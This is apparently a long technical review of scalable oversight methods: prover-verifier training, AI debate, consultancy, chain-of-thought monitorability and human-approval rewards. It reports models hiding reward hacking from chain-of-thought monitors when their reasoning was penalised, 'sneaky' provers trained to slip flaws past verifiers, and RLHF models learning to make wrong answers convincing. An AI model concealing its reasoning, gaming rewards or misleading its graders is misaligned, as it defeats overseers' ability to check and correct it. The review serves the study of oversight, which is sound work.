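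Google observed this by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also acted on the model's written reasoning, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Over the run, the model's use of terms related to reward hacking fell by 61%. But features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

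If we treat the 26% rise as a rise in the number of shortcuts, for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. The number the model took silently rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Terminology fell much more steeply, which suggests that the model also became less explicit about the shortcuts it still mentioned. A developer who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the training was working.

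Google also had a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, which suggests that the penalty on reasoning caused the effect, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

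Other accidents have had less visible effects. During training of several OpenAI models, the language models grading them could see reasoning they were not supposed to score. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* found no clear loss in how well monitors could use that reasoning, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage, and it kept its policy of not grading reasoning. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the outside AI safety group Redwood Research, mostly agrees with this analysis and adds that Anthropic has made the same mistake.

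The difference from Google's result may come from how strongly the reward depended on what the reasoning disclosed. A grader that can see the reasoning but mainly scores the answer gives the model little reason to hide anything. In the original prover-verifier game, the verifier's score depends directly on the written reasoning, and the sneaky role earns its reward by concealing a flaw. Kim and Lee's solver avoids this pressure because its weights stay fixed while the translator trains. A single model that reasoned privately and then wrote for a verifier would be less protected, because the same weights would produce both texts and training on the public one could still change the private one.

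### Training reasoning to be informative

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward does not guarantee that it will remain useful to a monitor. Researchers had noticed that training for correct answers sometimes makes a model's reasoning a better guide to its computation, especially early in training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju tested this across several model families in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) and found that the improvement depends heavily on the training data, including how diverse they are. A developer who rewards only correct answers still has to measure how training affects the reasoning.

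Developers may also be able to train reasoning directly without teaching a model to hide things. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's own output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces a reader's uncertainty about that output. The method doesn't need correctness labels or a monitor's verdict. This reward gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent, and the model may lose reward if it leaves out a plan that shapes its output.

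They tried the method on three models whose earlier training had made their reasoning less useful to monitors. One had learned to compress its reasoning, one had been trained against a monitor, and one had been trained on synthetic documents. Monitoring improved for all three. For models with undamaged reasoning, unsafe responses also became easier to predict.

This reward has a different aim from the verifier's score in a prover-verifier game. It does not favour correct conclusions, because reasoning that leads predictably to a wrong answer can be highly informative about the output. It also does not require every step that a human reader would need. A developer could use it to keep the reasoning informative and train a model to write a separate explanation for readers, but Bakker and Anwar's results concern only keeping the reasoning informative.

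## How debate works and where it departs from prover-verifier training

In prover-verifier training, the checker has to find a solution's errors unaided. Debate adds a second model that has an incentive to point them out. Irving and colleagues define the basic game in five steps:

1. Two debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. Both may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
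4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The game is zero-sum, so if the judge picks the first debater with probability p, the second wins with probability 1 − p. The judge follows a simple instruction, such as picking whoever said "the most useful true thing".

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge could have felt sure at any of these points and been wrong, so the debate should end only when one side doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind. A debater that changes its answer loses. If Alice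 switched to Hawaii, she would be admitting she couldn't defend Alaska against Bali.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument. A full case for Bali would have to cover its beaches, its weather, its cost and every rival destination. The debaters instead go straight to the point on which they expect to win. If Bob is a strong debater, his choice of one objection is evidence that he had no better one, so the judge also learns something about the objections he didn't raise. This inference fails with weak debaters, because Bob may have missed the flaw in Alice's answer.

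Irving and colleagues assume that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, they hope that both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also hope that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, can find this equilibrium and produce models about as capable as those trained without any safety measures. If the models are that capable, debate would have no equivalent of the legibility tax.

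Irving and colleagues' own experiment used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels the debaters revealed. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. The researchers regard this restriction as essential, because two models cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin. The result is encouraging about competition to select true evidence, but it is much weaker evidence about debates in ordinary language, where a debater can assert things the judge cannot check.

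### The father's age as a debate

Suppose two debaters argue over the problem about Shawna's father. One answers 36 and defends it with the sneaky prover's steps, while the other gives the right answer, 45. The second debater's best move is to point to the last line of those steps and say that 5 times 9 is 45. If the first debater denies this, the second can invite the judge to add up five nines: 9, 18, 27, 36, 45. The judge can settle the debate by checking that sum and doesn't need to work out Shawna's age, because the debaters agree that it is 9.

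An opponent could help more with the subtler solution from round 3, which makes Shawna five times as old as Aliya and arrives at 75. Its arithmetic is right, so a judge who checks only the calculations will accept it. The opponent would quote "three times" from the problem, so the judge would only have to check the error, not find it.

Debate also has to protect correct answers from bad objections. A dishonest critic could attack the correct answer, 45, by claiming that the father is five times as old as 3-year-old Aliya, which would make him 15. A judge who trusted the critic would reject a correct solution, which is a failure of completeness. The rules therefore let the defender reply, and the defender can again refute the false claim by quoting the problem.

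### Where the sneaky solution goes

A prover-verifier game may also produce solutions that give 36 and 45 as answers to the same problem, and anyone who compared them would know to check the last line. The verifier's training loss compares the scores of two solutions, but the verifier computes each score from one solution alone. If it has not learned what 5 times 9 is, it cannot use the other solution to find the error.

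The two provers also don't compete with each other for reward. The helpful prover's reward depends on its own solution's score and correctness label, and the sneaky prover's success on the same problem doesn't reduce it. With the simple reward of 1 plus the score, both earn 1.9 if the helpful prover writes a correct solution, the sneaky prover writes an incorrect one, and each solution scores 0.9. In debate, two equally convincing debaters would each win about half the time.

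Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to a debate with a single simultaneous turn, but conclude that consultancy is a closer match. In the consultancies of Michael and colleagues, the judge hears right and wrong answers defended on separate occasions, much as the verifier receives solutions from both prover roles. Unlike the judge, the verifier has its mistakes corrected in training.

| | Prover-verifier training | Debate (2018 proposal) | Consultancy |
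|---|---|---|---|
| Models in training | One prover with two roles, and the verifier | Two debaters, through self-play | Usually none, since it mostly serves as a test of judging |
| Does the grader learn? | Yes, in every round | Not from the game itself, though a model trained to predict people's verdicts may replace the human judge | No |
| Use of correctness labels | Training both prover and verifier | None in the reward | Assigning sides and scoring the judge |
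| What the grader reads | The problem and one solution | The question, both answers and all statements | The question and one side's case |
| Turns | One | Several | Several, often with questions from the judge |
| What the user receives | The helpful prover's solution | One debater's answer, without the debate | One model's answer and its defence |

Prover-verifier training needs correctness labels because the verifier reads a single solution, with no opponent to point out errors. When a sneaky solution fools the verifier, only the label can reveal the mistake. In debate, the opponent is supposed to reveal it, and the judge's verdict is used directly as the reward, so debate could apply to questions that have no answer key. However, nothing corrects a judge who makes the same error every time, and the debaters will learn to exploit that error.

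People do not have time to judge every debate in training, so Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict human verdicts. The model would learn from people's judgments of debates rather than from known answers. They expect it to need less ability than the debaters because they assume that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Developers could test the model by comparing its verdicts with a person's on the same debates.

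### Evidence that the judge cannot see

Most experiments on debate test whether reading a debate helps a judge, without training the models. The early ones used questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Michael and colleagues used humans as both debaters and judges. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). In both studies, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that people's confidence matched their accuracy better after a debate, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped the judges.

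An opponent is clearly useful when the judge can't see the story. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many errors in the human consultancies of Michael and colleagues arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent with access to the same story can quote the missing passage. The verifier in a prover-verifier game already sees the whole problem and is limited by its ability instead.

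Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) moved closer to that situation in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, which added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation. Debate still beat consultancy when the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. When nothing was hidden from the judge, however, the judge did little better with debate than alone. The 2026 studies mostly examine when debate does help such a judge.

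### A critic who knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested judges that could see both the problem and the proposed answer. A stronger model, the proposer, attempted the problem, and a critic read its answer and either agreed or disagreed with it. Both produced statements in two simultaneous rounds, and then a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In the comparison case, open consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid.

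The judges were scored with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "right" and "wrong". The F1 score for "right" combines the share of accepted answers that were right with the share of right answers that the judge accepted. The score for "wrong" does the same for rejections, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If half the answers are right, a judge who accepts everything gets 0.67 for "right" and 0 for "wrong", an average of 0.33.

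The table gives the percentage-point change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. It also gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer itself instead of summarising what the speakers said.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
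| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The last two changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first shrinks to 7.3 points with a simpler judge prompt, because the judge then does better under consultancy.

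Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when the judge sees only the problem and the answer. The judge also has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. Both conditions held for the three pairs that benefited, and neither held for the other two. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge at classifying answers, and the critic paired with Qwen3-4B was only 0.7 points better. The judges in these two pairs also did less checking of their own once a critic had spoken.

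Where debate helped, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong answers and rejected hardly any more right ones. This matters because macro-F1 can rise even when judges get no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the example with half the answers right, a judge who switched from accepting everything to tossing a coin would raise macro-F1 from 0.33 to 0.50. Guessing doesn't explain the gains here, because it would also have made judges reject many more right answers.

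The exchange of arguments contributed almost nothing, since a judge who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as one who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Replacing the critic with a second independent consultant did not close the gap on the programming problems, so the benefit came from the critic's check rather than from extra text or computation. For labelling answers, Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure that takes less computation, with one answer, one independent critique and a judge.

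That procedure differs considerably from the contest Irving and colleagues had in mind. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, and Elasky and colleagues describe it as closer to a verifier than to an advocate. When it erred, it usually endorsed a wrong answer and rarely invented a flaw. A critic trained to win might invent flaws more often, which might make the defender's replies more useful than they were here. The experiment is good evidence that a competent second opinion helps, but it did not test whether a judge can cope with a dishonest debater.

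The explanation also rests on only five pairs of models. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post rewritten in June, adds a mathematics task and gives a different condition, that debate helps once the judge is above some threshold of capability. The programming results fit either account, since the judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems by itself and the other two could solve 59% and 52%. On the puzzles, though, debate helped judges that could solve only 13% and 29%, so if there is a threshold, it is not the same solving rate for every task. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines where less structured debates stop being useful.

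### Judges who already have an opinion

The judges in Michael and colleagues' study began with no strong opinion, which the paper lists among its limitations. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose judges for their opinions. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. In one pair, about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s, the true statement is that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one is that it concerned exploratory research. A person who believes that such aircraft never existed will tend to accept the false statement.

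About half of the judges in each group held the correct general belief, and the other half held the mistaken one. They chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater defended its assigned statement in three turns of at most 100 words. In the consultancy group, a single copy defended one statement and answered the judge's questions. The five human experiments had 507 participants in total.

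With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (from 38 to 53 correct choices among 92 people), a statistically significant increase. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8% (from 41 to 39 among 80 people), which was not statistically significant. The debate group finished only seven correct choices above the 46 expected from guessing. It also started 10 percentage points below the consultancy group and ended about nine points above it. The results favour debate, but the study is too small to show by how much.

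An overseer could make use of the judges' confidence, since more confident judges were more often correct. Among people who had read a debate on the statement in question, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61.3% chose correctly, compared with 75.0% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Combining several people's choices also helped. When votes were weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% after them. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy further.

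Language models gave mixed results as judges. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a change that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also gave models a system prompt that assigned them a correct or mistaken general belief. With this prompt, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's. When Sonnet was assigned a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate but rose from 11% to 21% after a consultancy.

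Debate did help some models, so the paper's title is too sweeping. There are also reasons to expect debate to affect models less than people. The larger models probably knew many of the facts from training, so a debate could add little. The mistaken beliefs were artificial, and the models were prompted both to respond from their assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its mistaken view may have been following the first instruction. Still, the drop for Gemma-3-4B came without any such prompt, and large-scale training by debate would need model judges.

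Carro and colleagues report larger gains in accuracy for human judges than *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) does, which also grouped judges by their prior beliefs. This may be partly because Carro and colleagues' judges were less accurate to begin with.

When experimenters assign the consultant's answer, a judge who always accepts it scores only 50%. Deference is much harder to beat when the model is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with 192 people, who answered two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from the invented language Lojban. All of them could consult GPT-3.5, and half also read a one-turn debate in which it argued for each answer.

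People were right 69% of the time when they only consulted the model and 73% of the time with the one-turn debates. The model alone was right 75% of the time. The debates may have helped a little, but people would have done about as well by copying the model's answer. Recchia and colleagues did not test longer debates, and GPT-3.5 was an old and fairly weak model. Still, showing that debate beats consultancy with assigned answers does not show that it beats trusting a model that is usually right.

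### Debaters who may change their minds

Under the rules of Irving and colleagues, a debater that discovers its mistake must keep defending it or lose. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, drop this rule. Two models, which they call consultants, first answer a question independently. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree, for up to five turns. A weaker model then reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

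Jiang and colleagues used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two consultants was right. They tested two pairs of consultants, two weak judges and three sets of questions, and averaged the judges' accuracy over the twelve combinations:

| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate with fixed positions | 49.2% |
| Two consultants, no interaction | 57.0% |
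| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The stronger consultant's own first answer | 64.6% |

Debate did poorly here. On average, the judges did no better than if they had ignored the arguments and picked one of the two answers at random, which would be right half the time. They did better when the consultants argued without responding to each other. These judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, both far weaker than the models they were judging. With stronger judges, debate matched disagreement resolution or did slightly better, which agrees with Elasky and colleagues' finding that the judge has to be able to use what the critic says.

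Letting the consultants change their answers raised accuracy by 12.9 points over debate, but someone who knew which consultant was generally stronger could have done slightly better by taking its first answer, as the bottom row of the table shows. Despite the average gain, the method did badly on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, where GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 often persuaded each other to adopt the wrong answer. The judges' accuracy on these questions was 38.6% and 37.5%, compared with 58.0% and 56.8% when the two models made separate cases.

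The judge played a small part in this procedure. The consultants agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly, and say that both their method and debate are vulnerable if a model is dishonest. Prover-verifier training starts from the opposite assumption, that the strong model may be trying to get a wrong answer accepted. Two copies of such a model could agree on a wrong answer, and a judge that accepts almost every agreed answer would probably accept it.

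## Clear reasoning and true conclusions

People want a model's answer to have a true conclusion, written reasoning that a reader can check, and an honest account of how the model reached the conclusion. An answer can have any of these without the others.

The solution that gives Shawna's age as 9 and her father's as 45 is true and easy to check. The sneaky solution that ends in 75 is false but just as easy to read. False answers can also come with reasoning that nobody can follow. In one problem, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. A solution from early in the game's training leaves out the calculation that 48 glasses are left. It contains several paragraphs of speculation about Alex's motives and his relatives, and ends with the claim that 120 glasses "would only be 40%". Kirchner and colleagues include it among the incorrect solutions that the verifier scored highly.

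### A proof too long to read

A true conclusion can also rest on reasoning that no person could read through. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At one line per second, eight hours a day, a person would need about 590 days to look at each line once. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary mathematical prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

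Mathematicians nevertheless had good reason to accept the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks: that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves that exact statement, and that the proof is valid. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports from his own checks that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms and that a second checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind them.

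Whether reasoning can be checked depends on the checker. The proof assistant Lean applies fixed rules to each step, so persuasive wording can't affect its verdict, which makes it far sounder than a language model trained as a verifier. But Lean can check only what someone has written in its formal language, and most questions people ask a model have no such form.

Lean's verification also doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide is meant to be readable, but it reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others that it does not prove outright. A shortened Lean proof of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that still leaves out one of the bounds it needs. Readers of Rubinstein or Holtz can follow part of the argument but have to rely on Lean for the rest.

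Torres also mentions a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. Readers using AI models reported problems within hours of its release. If those problems are real, the draft reaches a true conclusion through faulty reasoning, and a grader that checked only the conclusion against an answer key would mark it correct.

None of these checks shows how a model found its answer. Kirchner and colleagues argue that in high-stakes settings correctness is more important than understanding the model. This is reasonable when a reader can check every step. But a model may have copied its answer and, like Kim and Lee's translator, added a derivation afterwards. Such a model may fail on the next problem, so the reader has learned little about how much to trust its next answer.

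### Truth as an input and as an output

Prover-verifier training starts from known answers and produces text that a weaker reader can check. Debate is meant to help people find answers they do not already have. Kirchner and colleagues expect prover-verifier training to be less relevant where known answers are too hard or expensive to collect.

In a talk called *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman says his group's work on debate aims to get models to reliably answer factual questions that no person could otherwise answer, such as which molecules might treat a new disease. He is content for many debates to end without a verdict, provided that the judge is right when confident. He is uneasy about having a model write a single argument for a person to check, because this relies too heavily on the person's reasoning being close to infallible. In a debate, the other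 side may point out a false assumption that the judge missed.

Debate did not always lead judges to the right answer in the study by Michael and colleagues, in which Bowman took part. Bowman reports that judges were about 84% accurate in the later stages, after months of practice, but were confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions.

In practice, debate needs known answers too. Bowman would train judges on many questions with checkable answers, then have them judge debates on harder, less familiar subjects. He calls it a big open question whether their skill would carry over. He also worries that people may have blind spots, such as types of argument they keep misjudging even after repeated correction. But a debate on a new question still includes an opponent with a reason to attack the answer, while someone using the helpful prover after prover-verifier training has only its solution.

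Prover-verifier training relies on habits carrying over to unlabelled questions. Suppose a developer trains a prover on arithmetic and then asks it whether two medicines are safe to take together. The prover still has to aim for correct answers, even though it was rewarded for correctness only in arithmetic, and write out the steps a reader needs. The reader also has to be able to catch its mistakes about medicines, which may be false statements of fact instead of miscalculations. Clear writing could carry over without the accuracy, giving the reader well-organised wrong answers.

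A developer might want to continue training on the unlabelled questions, where the verifier's score would be the only reward available. Kirchner and colleagues tried this reward on their labelled problems. They gave the prover no role and trained it on the score alone until its accuracy fell below 20%. They then added correct and incorrect solutions from the whole round to the next verifier's training data. In later rounds, the prover's accuracy generally took longer to fall below 20%, so the verifiers had become more robust to this kind of training. However, they needed labels both to retrain the verifier and to notice the fall in accuracy, because the score rose while accuracy fell.

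There was also no sign that this training made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors' accuracy did not change significantly over three rounds, but their judgements came from the same flawed pilot as those on the sneaky solutions.

### What acceptance is worth

Soundness links checkable reasoning to true conclusions. Write a for the share of a prover's solutions that are right, c for the share of right solutions that the checker accepts, and f for the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The probability that an accepted solution is right is:

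P(right, given accepted) = ac / (ac + (1 − a)f)

Suppose a prover writes 100 solutions, 60 of them right, and a checker accepts 57 of the right ones (95%). If the checker also accepts 5% of the 40 wrong solutions, it lets 2 through, and 57 of the 59 accepted solutions (97%) are right. If it accepts 40% of the wrong ones, it lets 16 through, and 57 of the 73 accepted solutions (78%) are right. The right solutions are equally clear in both cases, but more of the wrong ones look right in the second.

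The next table repeats the calculation for a prover that is correct only 20% of the time, as might happen on harder questions. The checker still accepts 95% of correct solutions.

| Wrong solutions accepted | Accepted answers that are right, prover right 60% of the time | Accepted answers that are right, prover right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97% | 83% |
| 40% | 78% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 20% |

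In the last row, the checker accepts right and wrong solutions equally often, so its approval adds no information.

Completeness matters less for trust. Suppose the prover is right 60% of the time, and the checker accepts only half of the right solutions and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 94% of the accepted answers would be right. The user would lose many good answers but could rely on those that remained.

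On unlabelled questions, nobody knows a or f. Estimating f requires solutions known to be wrong. A developer can measure f on labelled problems and hope it is the same on unlabelled ones, but there are reasons to expect it to be higher. The unlabelled questions may be harder for the checker, and further training against the checker would favour the errors it misses.

### What the grader grades

The calculation treats a solution as right or wrong, but leaves unclear whether this refers to the answer or the reasoning. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiments, the correctness label covered only the final answer, while the contractors had to judge the whole solution.

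The two standards conflict when flawed steps lead to the right number, as in the solution that adds 6 to Aliya's age and still ends at 45. A contractor who read carefully and followed the instructions would reject this solution, and would be marked wrong if scored against the label. Such cases are probably rare in grade-school arithmetic, because a wrong step seldom leads back to the right number.

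Unsound reasoning with a correct answer would be common on questions with few possible answers, because a guess is more likely to be right. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 60% of yes-or-no questions, always reaching the right answer, and guesses on the other 40%. Half of the guesses are right, so 80% of its answers are labelled correct. A quarter of those come with reasoning that does not support the answer. The verifier would learn to score such reasoning highly, and the helpful prover would learn to write more of it.

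### Human approval in place of a label

If there is no answer key, developers can reward human approval or a stand-in for it. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, this made people more likely to accept wrong answers to reading questions and wrong programs. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Less effort does not explain the change, since the evaluators spent slightly longer on each program from the trained model (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

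Wrong answers became convincing in different ways on the two tasks. On the reading questions, the model's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent. Before training, one argument began by defending answer A and ended by defending B, which made the error easy to spot. On the programming task, the model's programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied on tests instead of following the logic. In one example, a program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but it passed every test that the evaluators wrote. Legibility training might help with programs like these, but it would help less with a clear, consistent argument based on invented evidence.

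When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. This suggests the reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

A later replication casts doubt on how far the reading results apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original code and found that it cut each story to a few hundred tokens, though the average story has about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could judge only whether the trained model's argument sounded good. The trained model could do little better than guess, and in the replication it chose the same letter about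 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level expected from guessing. To separate the causes, they kept the newer model but removed the added text. Accuracy then stayed close to the guessing level, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the models see the full story.

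The replication covered one of the original paper's three settings and did not repeat the human study, so it leaves open whether people would still have accepted more of the wrong answers. For the programming task, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model was deliberately not shown the story, because human judges in an earlier debate study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper does not mention the restriction.

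They accept that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and question only whether this experiment shows it happening in a realistic setting. The reading results still apply to a grader that cannot see the evidence needed to settle a question. Such a grader rewards arguments that sound good, and the model learns to produce them. Humans grading unlabelled questions may be in a similar position if the questions are too hard for them, even when they can see all the evidence.

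### Deciding when to answer

A checker can also help decide which answers to withhold. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) uses a dialogue between a prover and a verifier to do this, without training either model or using correctness labels.

The prover chooses an answer to a multiple-choice question and supports it with three to five separate claims and a short argument. The verifier can accept, reject, or challenge the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover defends the claim or changes its answer, and the verifier decides again. This can continue for up to 12 turns. The system reports the answer only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it. A developer could pass the remaining questions to a stronger model or a person.

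Sedoc and colleagues tested several pairs of models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and on Humanity's Last Exam. The last two columns of the table follow from their figures and correspond to c and f in the acceptance formula.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | Prover's accuracy | Share of answers reported | Accuracy when reported | Right answers reported | Wrong answers reported |
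|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA | 77.8% | 43% | 97.6% | 54% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA | 76.8% | 77% | 84.2% | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Last Exam | 45.6% | 52% | 59.0% | 67% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | Last Exam | 20.1% | 31% | 15.2% | 23% | 33% |

GPT-5.4-mini let through few wrong answers but withheld almost half of the right ones. Haiku let through about half of the wrong answers on GPQA, yet 84.2% of the reported answers were right, mainly because Sonnet had answered most of the questions correctly. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, so its approval was a reason to trust an answer less. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted those it could not evaluate.

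They also argue that such a failure can warn users, without an answer key, that the questions are too hard for the verifier. But they detected the failure by comparing the accuracy of reported and withheld answers, which requires a key. Someone with unlabelled questions would see only how often the verifier accepted. Haiku's rate on the harder questions was low, at 31%, but so was GPT-5.4-mini's, at 43%, and GPT-5.4-mini's reported answers were almost always right. A developer would first have to test the verifier on labelled questions of similar difficulty.

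A simpler method, checking whether eight separate attempts by Sonnet gave the same answer, did about as well on GPQA. All eight agreed on 72% of the questions, and their answer was right 91.5% of the time. A version of the dialogue in which Haiku had to issue at least one challenge reported 65% of answers, with 89.9% accuracy, and used about six model calls per question instead of eight. But the two methods caught different errors. The eight attempts agreed on a wrong answer 12 times, and the dialogue withheld 8 of those answers. On the 54% of questions where the eight attempts agreed and the dialogue reported the answer, it was right 96.3% of the time.

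Sedoc and colleagues assume the prover honestly defends its best answer, and they say a strategic prover could defeat the protocol. Haiku accepted half of Sonnet's wrong answers on GPQA even though Sonnet was not trained to deceive it. A prover trained to get wrong answers accepted would probably succeed more often, and the untrained verifier would not learn from being fooled.

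## What one prover can prove, and what a second one adds

In a dialogue, a verifier can question doubtful claims, whereas the verifier in Kirchner and colleagues' game receives one finished solution. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they require, can be used to compare these formats. The comparison assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. The verifier follows its instructions without error, but its running time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube.

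### One written proof, many questions, two opponents

Suppose two railway maps have the same number of stations but use different names for them, and we want to know whether they show the same network. If they do, the prover can list which names correspond, and the checker can compare the lines one by one. Problems like this, in which every "yes" answer has a written proof that is quick to check, form the class NP.

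It is less obvious what the prover could write to show that the networks differ, but a checker that can ask questions can test the claim. The checker secretly picks one of the maps at random, makes a copy with the stations renamed and rearranged, and asks which map the copy came from. If the networks differ, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the copy fits both maps equally well and the prover can only guess, so a lying prover would answer correctly 20 rounds in a row about once in a million attempts.

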